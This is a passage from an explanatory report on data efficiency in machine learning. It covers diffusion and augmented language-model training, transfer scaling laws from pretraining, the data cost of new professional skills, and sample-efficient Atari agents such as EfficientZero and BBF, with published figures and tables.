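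Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same crossover. It came earlier for larger models and later with more or better text. In their largest test, a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters trained for about 150 epochs on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, or about 1.5 trillion tokens in total, and overtook an ordinary model with matched settings. They attribute the diffusion models' advantage to the variety of prediction orders, the extra computation per token and the constantly changing masks. They also found that adding noise to ordinary models helped but did not close the gap.

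Later comparisons suggest that the ordinary models did worse because they were poorly regularised. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the diffusion models' advantage to randomly hiding tokens. It finds that ordinary models do as well or better with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input or network during training. Xu and colleagues compared the two types using models with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens.

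| | Usual weight decay (0.1) | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion model | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model's loss is 0.28 lower. With strong weight decay, the two models are about equal, and they were also comparable at 140 million and 664 million parameters. The diffusion figures are upper limits on the true loss, so 3.48 doesn't show that diffusion is worse. Xu and colleagues also chose the weight decay to suit the ordinary model and reused it for the diffusion model. Their largest comparison was well below the 1.7 billion parameters in Ni and colleagues' coding test, where diffusion might still do better.

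Diffusion models and ordinary models both get their knowledge only from the original text, so any saving is a real gain in data efficiency. But weight decay, a much simpler change, gives an ordinary model most of the saving that researchers first credited to diffusion.

### Varying the task for an ordinary model

Diffusion models need many steps to write good text, handle variable lengths awkwardly, and don't fit the software developers have built for ordinary models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, therefore changed an ordinary model's training task but not its design. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens for 100 epochs or more and recorded its lowest loss on unseen text.

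| Change during training | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Read half the passages from right to left | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict up to five tokens ahead, usually the next one | 3.870 | 60 |
| Predict one to five tokens ahead, all equally often | 4.016 | 32 |
| Replace 5%, read half backwards, and predict ahead, usually one token | 3.805 | 68 |

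Replacing tokens at random probably works better than hiding them because the model has to identify which tokens are wrong, whereas a hidden token is obvious. Training a model to predict further ahead helps only if it still predicts the next token most of the time, which was about 64% of the time in the successful version.

The changes can also interfere with each other. Replacing 15% of tokens and predicting further ahead both worked well alone, but together they gave a loss of 3.995, hardly better than no change. The replacement tokens corrupted the nearby context that the model needed to predict several tokens ahead. Chen and colleagues got their best result by cutting the replacement rate to 5%. That combination raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.0% to 42.9%, but scores are noisy for models this small.

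Their baseline, like the one in the early diffusion comparisons, used too little weight decay. The value was 0.033, a third of the usual one and far below the settings that worked best for Kim and colleagues. Results from Xu and colleagues' hidden-token method are a better guide to how much of the gain remains under strong weight decay. In their token-by-token comparison at 1.4 billion parameters, the largest gains were often on common words and punctuation that followed something unusual, such as a rare name or garbled web text, where the ordinary model had presumably relied too much on memorised details.

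Hiding tokens lowered the loss by no more than about 0.03 in Xu and colleagues' strongly regularised models, compared with 0.105 in Chen and colleagues' weakly regularised one. The methods and data differ, but a developer who already uses strong weight decay should expect a reduction closer to the smaller figure.

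## How pretraining stands in for task data

Training a network on language gives it a much larger head start on related tasks such as programming than training on brackets or cellular automata gives it on language, where the benefit is small at best. Developers first train a language model at length on general text, which they call pretraining, and then more briefly on data for a particular task, which they call fine-tuning. Pretraining supplies most of the model's data, but it can greatly reduce the additional data the model needs to learn each new skill.

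### OpenAI's experiment with Python

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured how much task data pretraining replaces. They trained transformers to predict Python code. Some models started from random parameters, while others started from pretraining on 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles, or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. The researchers varied model size and the amount of Python code about ten-thousandfold each, and trained every model until its loss on unseen Python code stopped falling.

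The researchers defined the effective data transferred, D_T, as the extra Python that a model of the same size trained on Python alone would need to match the pretrained model. If a pretrained model reaches some loss after 1 million characters of Python, and a model starting from random parameters needs 101 million, then pretraining has replaced 100 million characters.

When Python was scarce, D_T followed a power law:

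D_T = k × (D_F)^a × N^b

D_F is the number of Python characters used for fine-tuning, N is the number of non-embedding parameters, and the other three symbols are fitted constants.

| Pretraining data | k | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Text and other code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

The exponent a determines how fast the data transferred grows with the amount of fine-tuning data. Because a is 0.18, ten times as much Python raises the data transferred only 1.5-fold, so pretraining replaces a smaller share of the total as the amount of Python grows. Hernandez and colleagues interpret a smaller exponent as a sign that the pretraining data is closer to the task.

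The exponent b describes how the data transferred grows with model size. It is 0.38, so increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the data transferred by 2.4. Because b was the same for both kinds of pretraining, the researchers suggest that it depends on the type of network and the task, not on the pretraining data.

For a model with 10 million parameters trained on 1 million characters of Python, the formula gives 19,000 × 12.0 × 457, or 104 million transferred characters. The multiplier in the table is the total of real and transferred characters divided by the number of real characters.

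| Parameters | Python used (characters) | Data transferred (characters) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 million | 104 million | 105 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 601 million | 602 |
| 10 million | 10 million | 158 million | 17 |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 909 million | 92 |

A model 100 times larger gains 5.8 times as much from the same pretraining text. Models trained only on a small amount of Python stopped improving as they grew, whereas pretrained models kept improving.

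Since b is about twice a, making the model ten times larger raises D_T about as much as using a hundred times more Python. The ratio is this high partly because extra Python adds so little to D_T in this range. It also can't hold over a much wider range. By the formula, the 1-billion-parameter model would need only about 600 characters of Python to match the 158 million transferred to the smaller model, which is far below the experiment's smallest dataset of about 100,000 tokens.

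Pretraining reduces only the amount of task data needed. The 1-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 24 billion characters of text, which replaced the equivalent of 0.6 billion characters of Python, or 40 characters of text for each character of Python. Adding 240 billion characters of other programming languages to the pretraining data raised the transfer only about tenfold for a model that had seen almost no Python. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that training on the target data is much better where enough of it exists.

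They also checked whether the benefit came from Python already present in the ordinary text. Python equal to 0.3% of the text would have explained the results, so they added that much. If stray Python had been responsible, the effective data should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the ordinary text.

### When pretraining hurts

Pretraining hurt small models when Python data was plentiful. For each model size, Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python data would bring the loss within about 1% of what unlimited Python data would give. The transfer law held below roughly a tenth of that amount. Near the full amount, small pretrained models did worse than models of the same size trained only on Python, and they did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times that amount.

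Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification because pretraining seemed to leave the network's parameters in a state that made it hard to adapt. They had done little to tune the training settings for large amounts of Python, and said that better settings might solve the problem and that large models might behave differently.

The same crossover appears in larger models, though much later. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, trained models with 2 billion parameters on single languages, starting from scratch or from a model that had already learned many languages. The pretrained models were ahead at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Longpre and colleagues do not explain the crossover. They found that the compute needed to reach it grew as the 1.65 power of model size, so the number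 of tokens grew as about the 0.65 power. A model ten times larger could therefore train on about 4.5 times as much text before its pretraining became a handicap. Few professional skills have close to 144 billion tokens of examples, so ossification is unlikely to matter for most of them.

Too much pretraining can also hurt performance when task data is scarce. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on this task than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though it was the better model before fine-tuning.

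They attribute the decline to parameters becoming more fragile as pretraining continues. When they added random noise of a fixed size to small test models, the damage grew steadily with the length of pretraining. Fine-tuning also disturbs the parameters, and eventually the damage outweighs the benefit of the extra pretraining text. Gentler fine-tuning reduces the damage but also limits how much the model can learn. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. They were trained on only about a seventh as much text per parameter, so the problem may appear mainly in small models trained for a very long time.

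### Later transfer laws

Later experiments generally confirm that pretraining saves scarce task data, but they don't confirm OpenAI's formula. In the most direct test, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (*How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, 2026) fitted the same equation to six tasks that involve reading electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Fine-tuning a pretrained transformer always took less data than training from scratch, but the exponent for model size was negative on all six tasks, so smaller models saved relatively more.

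The exponent for fine-tuning data was also different, at between 1.78 and 2.59 on three tasks that resembled the pretraining task and 0.42 on detecting structural heart disease, which resembled it less. When the exponent is above 1, the multiplier grows with more fine-tuning data, whereas for Python it shrinks. The tasks closer to pretraining had the larger exponents, which contradicts OpenAI's interpretation that a small exponent indicates closeness. These models had at most 200 million parameters and had learned in pretraining to recognise only six heart conditions, so the larger models may have had little more to learn from pretraining than the smaller ones.

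Size did help in particle physics. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. Their best-matched pretraining data lowered the loss at every model size and helped larger models more, though the largest had only 10.5 million parameters. The benefit lasted through fine-tuning on about 77 million jets, three times as many as in pretraining, with no sign of ossification.

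Pretraining had a much larger effect when its data more closely matched the task. Pretraining only on jets from light quarks and gluons lowered the loss but hardly changed the best way to divide compute between model size and data. When jets with the more complex shapes common in the final task were added, the best model for ten times the compute was only 1.7 times larger, compared with 3.3 times without pretraining, and the rest of the compute went into more data. The added jets were also more varied, and Uslu and colleagues didn't separate the effect of variety from that of a closer match.

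Other researchers use a fixed exchange rate between kinds of data. In Longpre and colleagues' formula for multilingual training, each token of another language counts as a fraction τ (tau) of a token in the target language. If τ were 0.1, for example, 100 billion tokens of Spanish would count as 10 billion tokens of Portuguese. The formula explained 98% of the variation in loss, compared with 64% for the Chinchilla formula. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) uses a similar exchange rate between types of medical scan. In these formulas, the transferred data grows in direct proportion to the source data, and the exchange rate doesn't depend on model size. But they describe training on several kinds of data together, while OpenAI's formula describes fine-tuning, so both could be right.

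Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asks how much further pretraining could reduce the need for task data. Barnett fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model at 15 stages of its pretraining and fitted the loss as

L = (A / p^α + G) / f^β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the floor. G is the transfer gap, the part of the bracket that remains no matter how long pretraining continues. G was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for biographies of people in an invented universe.

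Under Barnett's fitted constants, extending the model's pretraining from 143,000 steps to infinity would cut the mathematics text needed for a given loss about 40-fold, but the number of invented biographies needed by only about 15%. The mathematics figure is very uncertain, since moving G and β by one standard error each gives anything from about 13-fold to nearly 300-fold. The contrast still makes sense, because general pretraining text doesn't contain the facts in invented biographies.

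G doesn't depend only on distance, however. It was only 0.55 for the genome of a house cat, which has nothing to do with English. Barnett attributes this to the genome having little structure for a model to learn, so even a poorly prepared model has little to gain from fine-tuning.

These formulas also differ in how they combine pretraining and fine-tuning. In Barnett's, more pretraining reduces how much each additional fine-tuning example can help. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, add separate terms for pretraining data, model size and fine-tuning data, so an extra fine-tuning example lowers the error by the same amount however much pretraining came before. They tested image classifiers with no more than 38 million parameters. The question is also unsettled in theory. Shabanzadeh and Wu (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws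 in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, note that earlier analyses of simple statistical models did not establish when transfer learns at a strictly better rate than training on one dataset alone.

### Getting more from the same task data

The amount of task data a model needs also depends on how the developer uses that data. Ordinary fine-tuning puts all of it at the end of training. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) mixed general web text into this last stage, which developers normally do only to stop a model forgetting its earlier training. They found that it also improved performance on the target task. Their models had 150 million parameters and trained on about 4 billion tokens, including only 4 million unique tokens from the target task.

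Changing the whole training run helped much more. In ordinary fine-tuning, the learning rate falls almost to zero at the end of pretraining and then has to rise again. Kotha and Liang kept it high until the last tenth of a single run and placed the task data near the end. They then searched for the best way to spread task data and general text across the run. The multipliers below are relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and the last row combines two successive gains that Kotha and Liang report.

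| Training method | Code | Mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with general text mixed in | 1.09 | 1.49 | 1.87 |
| One continuous run | 9.92 | 6.37 | 2.77 |
| One continuous run with the best mixture | 15.2 | 15.9 | 13.3 |

Much of the apparent need for task data in this experiment therefore came from the standard training recipe. The 17.5-fold saving that Kim and colleagues got from ensembles on mathematical text also supports this. But the largest gains here require control over pretraining, which a company fine-tuning someone else's model doesn't have. When Kotha and Liang mixed general text into the fine-tuning of 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, success at navigating websites rose by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque rose by 2%.

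### How much data one more skill takes

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel observes that models that have read trillions of tokens still need hundreds of experts and a great deal of practice to learn each new skill. That is more than would be expected if pretraining replaced so much task data. He argues that even if pretraining makes up for models' lack of evolution, it doesn't explain why they need so much more data afterwards. Companies that supply training data, for example, advertise for lawyers to draft realistic securities filings, consultants to write up market research, and people to turn old documents into polished Word files.

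According to Patel, reinforcement learning can only strengthen a correct solution if the model already has some chance of producing it. Until then, experts have to supply worked examples.

A few examples or a manual are often enough when a task is close to what the model already knows. A current model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, or pick up a project's coding conventions within a single session. OpenAI's transfer law gives a rough idea of why. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated it to a model the size of GPT-3 and estimated that pretraining on text alone would be worth 370 million characters of Python. Adding 300 characters of examples to the prompt would multiply that by 2.8. They call these estimates speculative because the calculation treats examples in a prompt as fine-tuning data and extends the formula a hundredfold in model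 size and 100,000-fold in data.

Some measurements of fine-tuning also support the reply. *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2025) examines how professional market analysts' work of identifying customers' needs from what they say about products can be done by a language model. A fine-tuned model improved steadily as the number of examples rose from 75 to 600, then stopped improving. It did equally well whether the 600 examples covered ten product categories or four. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) also finds that some tasks need few examples, while others need many more. It describes a method that predicts how many examples a new task will need from a sample of 32, and the predictions remain informative with as few as 8.

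Patel's figure of hundreds of experts reflects what companies buy, which may be far more than a model needs. He notes that a company can spread the cost of teaching a skill over billions of sessions, so even very wasteful training can be profitable. Such a company has little reason to find out how few examples would be enough. On the other hand, finding customer needs is only one step in an analyst's job, and a model that can do it after 600 examples may still be far from doing the whole job.

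The transfer law also suggests why a model needs so much more task data to become professionally reliable than to make a passable attempt. With 1 million characters of Python, the 1-billion-parameter model in the worked example has the equivalent of about 600 million. To double that equivalent, it would need about 40 million characters of real Python, 40 times as much. Tasks that depend on facts or habits missing from public text, such as a firm's unwritten rules, are more like Barnett's invented biographies, for which more pretraining hardly helps.

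It remains unclear how quickly the need for task data falls as models grow. If OpenAI's exchange rate for Python applied to professional skills, a model ten times larger would need about a hundredth as much expert data to reach the same level. But Patel describes rising spending on expert data, with suppliers earning billions of dollars a year and soon tens of billions. Total spending can rise while the need per skill falls, because developers are also teaching more skills and aiming for higher standards. The electrocardiogram results show that larger models don't always save more data, and none of these experiments fine-tuned a frontier model on professional work. A developer could measure how quickly the need falls by fine-tuning models of several sizes on the same expert examples and counting how many each needs to reach a fixed score.

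## Learning Atari games from two hours of play

Language models can learn new skills from little data, but only after training on an enormous amount of text. Researchers have used video games to measure how quickly a network can learn without pretraining. The best agents start from random parameters and, after about two hours of play, beat a human reference score in more than half of the games in a standard test.

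These agents use reinforcement learning. At every step, the agent receives the image on the screen and chooses an action, such as moving left or firing. The game returns a new image and a reward, usually the points gained. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The agent has to learn which actions were correct from the rewards alone, and a reward may arrive hundreds of steps after the actions that earned it.

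### The Atari 100k test

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser et al., 2019) introduced the test. An agent gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games and learns each game separately. Each action lasts four frames, so at 60 frames a second the agent gets 111 minutes of play per game. DQN, the DeepMind agent that made deep networks successful on Atari in 2015, used 200 million frames per game, or about 925 hours.

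Kaiser and colleagues chose games that existing methods could already learn with enough play. That excludes games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the first reward is very hard to reach. The test therefore measures how fast agents learn fairly tractable games.

Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random play) / (human score − random play)

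In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human reference is 30.5. An agent that earns 59.3 points has a score of 200%.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023) reports that the human reference was a professional games tester who practised for about two hours before the scored session, so the agent and the tester had similar amounts of practice. The origin of the human scores is less certain. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) attributes them to the DeepMind paper on DQN, while *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) takes its human scores from a different paper from 2016. The reference is a modest standard. Human world records average about 123,000% on the same scale, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), though a few games with huge records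 probably dominate that average.

### How EfficientZero learns

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, presented EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the human reference on both the mean and the median of this test. They started from MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns a world model, which is a simulator of the game, and uses it to plan. MuZero has three connected networks:

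- One turns the latest screen images into a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation.
- Another takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and the reward. This is the world model.
- A third looks at a state and estimates which actions are promising and how much reward will follow.

Before each move, EfficientZero runs 50 simulations inside the world model. A simulation starts at the current state and follows a path of imagined actions until it reaches a state the search has not tried yet. The networks evaluate that state, and the result updates the estimates for every action on the path. At each fork, the search takes the action with the highest value of

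Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the action so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the probability the policy network gives the action, N is the number of simulations that have passed through this state, and n is the number that chose this action. (The full formula has a further term that has little effect with 50 simulations.) Suppose that 13 of 16 simulations have gone left, with an average result of 0.50, and 3 have gone right, with an average of 0.45. If the policy network gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, left scores 0.75 and right about 0.83. The search tries right next because fewer simulations have chosen it.

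The search also trains the policy network. If 35 of the 50 simulations began by moving left, the network learns to give left a probability of about 70% in that state. The next search then starts from a better policy.

On its own, MuZero did badly with two hours of play, and Ye and colleagues made three changes.

The largest was a consistency loss. MuZero's world model learns only from errors in rewards, values and action choices, which are a few numbers per step and often zero in games with rare rewards. EfficientZero also trains its model to make each predicted state match the state it computes from the next real screen. A state has at least a few hundred numbers, so the model learns much more from every step of play. To check the effect, Ye and colleagues trained a separate network to turn predicted states back into images. It could recover the basic scene only when the agent had trained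 with the consistency loss.

Ye and colleagues also changed how the agent predicts rewards. In Pong, a player can see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball, but can't easily tell on which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero therefore predicts the sum of the rewards over the next few steps instead of each one separately. They compared the two methods on the same 100,000 steps of Pong. Predicting separate rewards fitted the training data better but did worse on new data, a sign of overfitting.

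The last change adjusts how EfficientZero learns from old experience. With so little data, the agent has to keep learning from moves it made when it played badly, and the rewards that followed those moves underestimate what it could earn now. For recent experience, EfficientZero estimates the value of a state from five real rewards plus a new search from the state reached after them. It uses fewer real rewards as the experience ages, down to two for the oldest. In the game Up N Down, this cut the average error in the value estimates from 0.66 to 0.57. The agent also repeats the search on stored positions with its latest networks, so that the policy learns from up-to-date search results. DeepMind had already built this step, called reanalysis, into the version of MuZero that Ye and colleagues used.

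EfficientZero's mean score was 194.3% and its median was 109.0%. Ye and colleagues then removed one change at a time.

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| Without the consistency loss | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| Without summed rewards | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without the correction for old experience | 147.5% | 83.6% |
| MuZero | 56.2% | 22.7% |

The consistency loss matters most, and the gap is large enough to trust. Smaller differences are less reliable because Ye and colleagues trained only three agents per game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found that comparing medians reliably on this test takes 50 to 100 runs, more than is practical for most projects. They recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the scores of the middle half of all runs.

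### BBF and the effect of size

Schwarzer and colleagues showed that an agent can learn this quickly without planning, which EfficientZero's success had suggested might be necessary. Their agent, BBF, uses a single network to estimate the total reward that will follow each possible action, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. If the network valued a move at 5, and the move earned 1 point and led to a situation worth 6, training raises the estimate towards about 7.

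BBF learns quickly because of how it trains this network:

- The network has 15 layers, each four times the usual width, where older agents had a few small ones.
- It makes eight updates per action. DQN made one update every four actions.
- Every 40,000 updates, training resets the last layers to random values and moves the earlier ones halfway towards random values. The stored experience remains, so the network relearns from all of it. Without resets, networks tend to overfit to their first experiences.
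- After each reset, the agent at first counts ten real rewards in its estimates, then gradually reduces this to three. Long sequences speed up learning at first, but short ones lead to better final estimates.
- Weight decay further limits overfitting, and the network also learns to predict its own future states, much as EfficientZero does.

BBF's interquartile mean was 104.5%, compared with 102.0% for EfficientZero. BBF took about 10 hours on half of an Nvidia A100 chip, while EfficientZero took about 8.5 hours on four graphics chips and roughly 512 processor cores.

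Making the network larger helped BBF only because of the agent's other design choices. When Schwarzer and colleagues widened the network, with two updates per action, BBF's score rose until the network was four times its usual width and was about the same at eight times. The score of SR-SPR, the agent BBF was based on, peaked at one to two times the usual width and then fell sharply. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in language models trained repeatedly on a small amount of text, where larger models did better only with much stronger weight decay.

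Enlarging BBF further made it worse. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) widened the network from 39 million parameters to 210 million, again with two updates per action, and the interquartile mean fell from 84% to 72%. Combining five networks of the original size, with 195 million parameters in total, raised it to 96%. The ensemble took about 8 times as much compute as one BBF agent, and the single wide network took 14 times as much. This also resembles the results on text, where averaging several models beat enlarging one. But Feigenbaum and colleagues did not retune the resets or weight decay for the wide network, so a network of that size might not do worse with better settings.

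EfficientZero is further evidence that size is not the main reason these agents learn quickly. Ye and colleagues cut the main stack of layers in MuZero's world model from 16 blocks to one, and report that using the much smaller network did not hurt performance with so little data. In reinforcement learning, a larger network can learn more from limited experience, but a small one that plans can do at least as well.

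The size of BBF's data saving depends on the comparison. BBF needed a fifth as much play as SR-SPR to reach an interquartile mean of 100%, and at most a sixteenth as much as DQN and several of its successors. After two hours of play, BBF scored about the same as DQN did after 500 times as much. The figure of 500 is the least informative, because DQN's designers were not trying to save data. Ye and colleagues also use DQN as the baseline when they say EfficientZero needs 500 times less data.

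Schwarzer and colleagues also tested BBF on 29 Atari games they had not used to develop it, with the console sometimes repeating the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose. These games were considerably harder, but BBF still roughly matched DQN on them with 1/500 as much play.

### EfficientZero V2 and later agents

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the computation needed for planning and extended planning to simulated robots, whose joints can move by any amount. On Atari, the search divides a total of 16 simulations among up to eight candidate actions. It repeatedly drops the weaker half of the candidates and uses the remaining simulations on the rest, until one action is left.

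V2 also gets more from old experience. It estimates the value of an older position by running a new search and averaging the results of the simulated paths, instead of using the rewards that followed. These estimates would be misleading if the world model were inaccurate, so V2 uses them only after 40,000 training steps. It still relies on real rewards for the newest experience.

V2's published mean is 242.8% and its median is 128.6%. These don't quite match the game scores in the same table, which give a mean of about 268% and a median of about 123%. Either way, V2 has the highest mean of the agents discussed here. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still called it the state of the art in July 2025. Agents that practise inside a world model but don't search before each move, such as the Dreamer family, score lower. *Simulus* (2025) reports one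 of the best results for this kind of agent, a mean of 164.5%, with 13 games above the human reference.

### What the averages hide

A few games can account for a high mean score. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) describes an agent with a mean of 139% but an interquartile mean of 65%. V2's scores are just as uneven, and it beats the human reference in only 15 of the 26 games.

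| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 1,383% |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 1,244% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 118% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 29% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 4.5% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 99.8 | 0.1% |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0% |

Five games, including Breakout and Demon Attack, account for about two thirds of the summed scores behind V2's mean. Many of the highest scores are in games that reward fast, exact reactions, so they may partly reflect better reflexes rather than faster learning.

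Capping each game's score at 100% before averaging gives a fairer summary of how close an agent comes to the human reference. An agent would then score 100% only if it at least matched the human in every game.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Games above human | Mean with games capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero (2021) | 194% | 109% | 14 | 63% |
| BBF (2023) | 225% | 92% | 12 | 66% |
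| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 243% | 129% | 15 | 66% |

The capped figure for V2 comes from its average score in each game, and the other two come from results that Schwarzer and colleagues published. This measure improved little between 2021 and 2024. Most of the increase in the mean came from games where agents were already better than the tester.

The worst failures are in games with sparse rewards, where most actions earn nothing. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. Random play never gets there, and V2 didn't learn to either. In Private Eye, several versions of EfficientZero scored exactly 100, which suggests that they found one small reward and little else. If an agent never comes across a reward, it can't learn the reward's value or train its world model to predict it. At least some of these failures are avoidable, since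 BBF scored 25.5 in Freeway, close to the human score of 29.6.

### Whether imagined play counts as experience

Byrnes's objection that rehearsal takes the place of new experience is strong here, because these agents rehearse heavily. EfficientZero makes 120,000 updates, each on 256 stored positions, so it revisits each position about 300 times on average. BBF revisits each one about 256 times.

EfficientZero also repeats its 50-step search for 99% of the positions it revisits. That comes to at least 1.5 billion imagined moves, or about 15,000 for every real one. Playing that many moves at the games' normal speed would take about three years without a break. Kaiser and colleagues' earlier agent trained for 15 million steps in its simulator, 150 times as many as it took in the real games.

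The usual reply is that imagined moves count as compute, not data. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that an agent with an accurate world model can improve its policy entirely in imagination, and needs real play only to build the model. Everything the model contains about the game comes from those two hours of play. In Private Eye, for example, years of imagined practice could not reveal rewards the agent had never found. Developers want to replace real trials with computation when the trials are slow or dangerous, as they are for robots or medical treatments.

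This reply is right about how much data the agents need. Byrnes's objection is stronger against the further claim that the agents learn as well as a brain does. A tester who practised for two hours could not have rehearsed for three years, so they must have learned far more from each moment of play or already known much of what the game required.

### What human players already know

Knoche cites an experiment that Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) ran to measure how much people rely on earlier knowledge, described in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and collects a key to open a door, then changed how it looked without changing its rules. A different group of 120 people played each of the main versions without being told the goal.

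| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures that hide where one can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks that hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of this visual knowledge hidden | 20 | 40 |

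Very general knowledge mattered most. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell where the objects were than when they could see objects but not recognise them. Nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did with plain blocks. The elevenfold increase in the last row probably understates the effect, because many people gave up before finishing. Players in that version still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left.

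Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what objects were, where they were or what a player could do with them made no significant difference to how fast it learned. The agent learned more slowly only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network has a built-in tendency to treat similar shapes alike.

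This evidence makes the Atari results more impressive. *EfficientZero: How It Works*, an online essay, points out in the agent's favour that the tester had two hours of practice on top of a lifetime of seeing objects and pursuing goals, while EfficientZero had only the two hours. But the tester can use that experience again to learn the next game, or to learn to drive, whereas the agent starts each new game from random parameters.

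Prior knowledge may not explain the whole human advantage, however. In another simple game, people needed about 3,000 actions with recognisable objects and 6,500 without them, while the agent needed about 4 million in both cases. Even without recognisable objects, then, the agent needed about 600 times as many actions as people did. But people still knew about physics, controls and how games usually work, and the agent was much older than EfficientZero, so the remaining gap can't be attributed solely to people having a better learning algorithm.

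Knowledge can also mislead people. When Dubey and colleagues put a princess in plain view and hid rewards elsewhere, people went straight to the princess and ended the game. A program moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

If the agents fail in games with sparse rewards because they lack knowledge, supplying it should help. In *LLM-Explorer* (2025), a language model guided a DQN agent's exploration, and the agent improved in 13 of 15 games. Its score in Freeway rose from 18% of the human reference to 70%, but its average over all the games was only 20%. General knowledge also does not replace practice. In *AtariBench* (2026), agents trained on each particular game came first in 14 of 16 games, ahead of current models that can interpret images and text.

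## How fast reinforcement learning has come to need less experience

EfficientZero and BBF learn an Atari game from two hours of play, while DeepMind's DQN took about 925 hours in 2015. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) estimated that, up to 2020, the amount of play an agent needed to reach a fixed score on Atari halved every 10 to 18 months.

### Dorner's doubling times

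Dorner measured sample efficiency from published training curves, without training any agents. Most papers on reinforcement learning include such a curve, which plots an agent's score against its experience so far. Dorner chose a target score, read off how many samples (frames or steps of play) each agent needed to reach it, and noted the lowest number published by each date. Sample efficiency is one divided by that number, and an exponential curve fitted to these record lows gives its doubling time. For example, if the best agent needed 100 million frames at the start of 2016 and 25 million at the start of 2018, efficiency doubled twice in 24 months, so the doubling time is 12 months.

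| Tasks | What the agent receives | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, median human-normalised score | Screen images | 10 to 18 |
| Making simulated bodies walk, run or hop | Readings of the simulation's state | 5 to 24, average 11 |
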